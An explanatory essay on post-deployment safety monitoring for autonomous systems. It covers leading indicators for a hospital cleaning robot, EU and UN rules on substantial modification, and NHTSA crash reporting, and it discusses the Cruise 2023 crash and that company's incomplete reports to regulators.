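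The assumptions in the safety case are a good place to look for leading indicators, which is the approach of Leveson, in *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program*. Fratrik and Nneji likewise include the truth of those assumptions among the questions that UL 4600's indicators should answer. For the cleaning robot, a short list might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

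| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person an hour steps in front of each robot | Stops for people per hour of operation | Weekly average of 1.2 | Leading |
| The robot brakes at 1.0 m/s² or more on a dry floor | Deceleration measured at each stop | No stop below 1.0 m/s² | Leading |
| No more than one stop in 1,000 fails | Stops that end less than 0.2 m from a person | Seven in any 3,000 stops | Leading |
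| The robot does not hit people | Contacts with people | None | Lagging |

The third threshold allows for chance. If the robots' true failure rate is one in 1,000 stops, the maker should expect three failures in a batch of 3,000, but four or more will occur about a third of the time. A threshold of three would cause many needless investigations. With a threshold of seven, only about 1% of batches would trigger a false alarm, but if the failure rate tripled, a batch would still have nearly a one-in-three chance of passing. The maker should record this trade-off in the safety case, because an auditor can't tell from the number alone whether somebody calculated it or picked it to avoid investigations.

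Koopman points out that if a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single incident might be the one it allowed for or the start of a trend, and only data from the whole fleet can show which.

### When more people step in front of the robot

Suppose the safety case assumes that one person an hour steps in front of each robot, and that the robot fails one stop in 1,000. Then:

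1 stop per hour × 1 failure per 1,000 stops = 1 failure per 1,000 hours

In service, the logs show five people an hour:

5 stops per hour × 1 failure per 1,000 stops = 1 failure per 200 hours

Failures are now five times as frequent, although the safety protocol still uses the same detector, brakes and trigger distance, and repeating the original tests would give the same results. A hospital with 20 robots that each work ten hours a day now has a failed stop every day instead of every five days.

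The leading indicator would reveal this almost immediately, because each robot would stop for about 50 people in its first ten-hour day instead of ten. Counting failures on one robot would take much longer. Even at the assumed rate, the robot would have an 18% chance of failing at least once in its first 200 hours, so one failure in that time would be weak evidence.

The investigators should first check that the count is right, since the software might record one hesitant visitor as five people. If it is right, they need to find the cause. Perhaps the maker counted people at night and the hospital runs the robots during visiting hours, or staff have stopped making way for the robots. Cleaning at night would reduce the number of encounters, but the detector may miss more people in dim light. The maker could instead improve the robot until it fails only one stop in 5,000, which would bring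 failures back to one per 1,000 hours. To support that claim, the maker would need about 15,000 trials without a failure, by the earlier rule of three.

Whatever the maker chooses, it has to correct the assumption in the safety case and recalculate the risk. Denney and Pai point out that existing methods often skip the recalculation. An indicator can show that a claim is no longer true without showing how much more dangerous the system has become. They propose feeding field measurements back into the model that produced the original risk estimate. Their example is a self-taxiing aircraft with a limit of one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. The calculation is harder for the aircraft than for the robot because several safeguards, including runtime monitoring and emergency braking, would all have to fail before the aircraft left the runway.

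### Can following distance predict crashes?

In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators to the UN's working group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the research tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 dataset. The area under the curve for distinguishing crashes from normal driving was 0.883 for distance headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead) and 0.832 for time-to-collision (that gap divided by the closing speed).

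For each alarm threshold, the curve plots the share of crashes that would raise an alarm against the share of normal driving that would raise a false one. An area under the curve of 0.883 means that the indicator would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Guessing would give an area of 0.5, and a perfect indicator would give 1.

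This is a good score, but it doesn't mean 88.3% of alarms are correct. An indicator with about this area might catch 80% of crashes while raising false alarms in 20% of normal driving. If 10 of every 100,000 stretches of driving ended in a crash (an invented figure), the indicator would catch eight of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms. A manufacturer could still watch for a rise in total alarms, but it couldn't sensibly investigate each one.

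The drivers in the dataset were also all human. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) explains that SHRP 2 recorded 34.5 million miles of commuters' driving. An algorithm flagged possible events from signs such as harsh acceleration and swerving, and researchers checked them on video. Headway would be a poor guide to the safety of an automated driving system that kept a perfect distance from the car ahead but crashed because it failed to recognise a pedestrian.

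The timing of the warning matters too. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) proposes judging an indicator by whether it raises the alarm before the collision becomes unavoidable. The cleaning robot needs 0.8 m to stop from full speed, so an alarm at 0.5 m would distinguish collisions from ordinary cleaning very well but come too late to prevent a collision at that speed. The two areas don't measure how early the warnings came. They also don't show whether a fleet with more short headways this month will have more crashes next month, which is what a regulator would most like to know. The Commission plans to extend the work to other datasets and to collect field data, which could help answer that question.

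### Deciding whether a change needs new approval

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. Before the first assessment, a provider that intends to retrain its system every month should therefore describe the retraining and the tests that each new version must pass.

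A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider. Under the amended Article 25 in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

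The Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" more narrowly. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain further protective measures, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, so a hospital should be careful about letting its own technicians raise the robot's speed.

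Neither definition covers the rise from one person an hour to five, because nobody modified the robot. The risk is now five times what the maker calculated, but the increase alone would not trigger a new assessment, so the maker has to notice it through its own monitoring.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires road vehicle manufacturers to determine whether a software update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The responsible UN working party adopted amendments on software identification and updates in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

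When updates are frequent, each change may look too small to matter. Ten updates that each delayed the robot's reaction by 0.02 s would together add 0.2 m to its stopping distance at full speed, which is the entire clearance. The maker should therefore compare each new version with the last one an assessor examined, as well as with the version it replaces.

### Three reporting regimes

Outsiders can check the maker's monitoring only if they receive some of the results. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life, and to use the data to check that the system still complies. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Connected Automated Driving describes the UN rules as combining monitoring with reports of "critical and significant occurrences". In the United States,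 NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on or within 30 seconds after it is switched off. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed.

| | AI Act | UN automated-driving rules | NHTSA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Critical and significant occurrences | Crashes that meet set criteria |
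| When | Within 15 days of learning of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In short-term and periodic reports | Within 5 days for the most serious; otherwise by the 15th of the next month |
| Duty to monitor performance | Yes | Yes | No |

Until a provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also forbids it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. If the Commission copied this rule into the machinery requirements, the cleaning robot's maker would have to inform the authorities of a collision before installing a new detector.

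The UN rules are in some ways the most ambitious, but much of the detail is in guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance includes reporting templates with thresholds for critical occurrences. One proposed example of a reportable maintenance problem is a repairer not following the manufacturer's instructions. For the older regulation on automated lane keeping, GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal that approval authorities upload information on remedial action to a shared database within 14 days. This would help countries that accepted a foreign approval learn about faults found elsewhere.

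NHTSA's order is the easiest to apply because it defines a crash broadly and objectively. A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle is towed away. The company must report most other crashes of these systems monthly, but not those in which another vehicle hit its car and caused no more than $1,000 of damage.

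The order does not require companies to report dangerous behaviour that involves no crash, such as interfering with an emergency vehicle. NHTSA can investigate such cases using other information, and in July 2026 its head said that self-driving car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of this interference (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so if the Act's reporting rules applied to cars, they could cover a death that followed a delay to an ambulance.

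### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m, seriously injuring her.

The version of NHTSA's order then in force (NHTSA, 2023) required Cruise to report the crash within a day and send an update after ten days. Cruise's reports described the first impact but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials in meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things.

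The reports left out the dragging, so an official reading them would have concluded that another driver caused the accident and that the Cruise car could have done little to avoid it. The dragging revealed a separate fault in the car's software, which had misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over with the pedestrian underneath. The rest of the fleet ran the same software, and in November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

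California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

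The fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt the business much more. The current order allows civil penalties of up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, but even a large penalty works only if someone discovers the omission.

Regulators are still working out what should happen after an automated vehicle stops itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UK paper from September 2026 lists open questions about manufacturers' obligations after such a stop, including what they should record and report.

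### The cost of reporting and the incentive not to look

The paperwork itself is cheap. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that 110 companies will file about 9,600 reports a year, at roughly two hours each. The estimated total is 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. Even at an assumed $150 an hour, the industry would spend less than $3 million a year.

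The indirect costs are larger, because a report can lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or bad publicity, and a company that monitors its vehicles carefully will find more to report. The order partly counters this by requiring companies to report alleged crashes, which they may learn about from any source, including the news and customer complaints, so a company can't delay by declining to verify a complaint. But the order doesn't require companies to look for incidents that nobody has complained about, whereas Article 72 of the AI Act would require active monitoring.

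NHTSA also rejected requests to collect fleet mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of problems, not to rate companies' safety. That choice is defensible, but without mileage a large, careful fleet can look worse than a small, reckless one. NHTSA acknowledges that companies also confused basic categories under earlier versions of the order, sometimes reporting driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa.

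The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden, which is reasonable for individual reports. If 1,000 cleaning robots each had to stop for 50 people a day and failed one stop in 1,000, they would produce 50 near misses a day, and reporting them at two hours each would take 100 hours. But one person could total the month's failed stops and all stops in an afternoon, and those totals would be more useful to a regulator than most of the individual reports.

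NHTSA's better reason for refusing to require independent verification is that it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. It compares these reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates further when it sees a need. But verification could come later. An inspector could pick a few reports at random each month and ask for the complete recordings, including the minutes after the crash. In the Cruise case, this would probably have exposed the dragging without relying on anyone at the company to mention it.

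The benefits of reporting are harder to estimate in dollars, but reports can reveal a fault in one vehicle before the same fault injures people elsewhere. NHTSA says reports on driver-assistance systems have informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work. Preventing a few serious injuries a year would easily justify $3 million of paperwork, so the case for mandatory crash reports is strong. Publishing every near miss is harder to justify, because companies might respond by defining near misses narrowly or recording fewer of them.

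A regulator can reduce that incentive by treating honestly reported problems more leniently than concealed ones. The Campbell Institute (2025), a workplace-safety research centre, found that non-punitive reporting helps organisations keep using their safety indicators. US aviation has long worked this way. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't fine or suspend someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The hospital's contract could likewise charge no penalty for near misses that the robot maker reports within a week, but let the hospital cancel if its own cameras show one that the maker left out.
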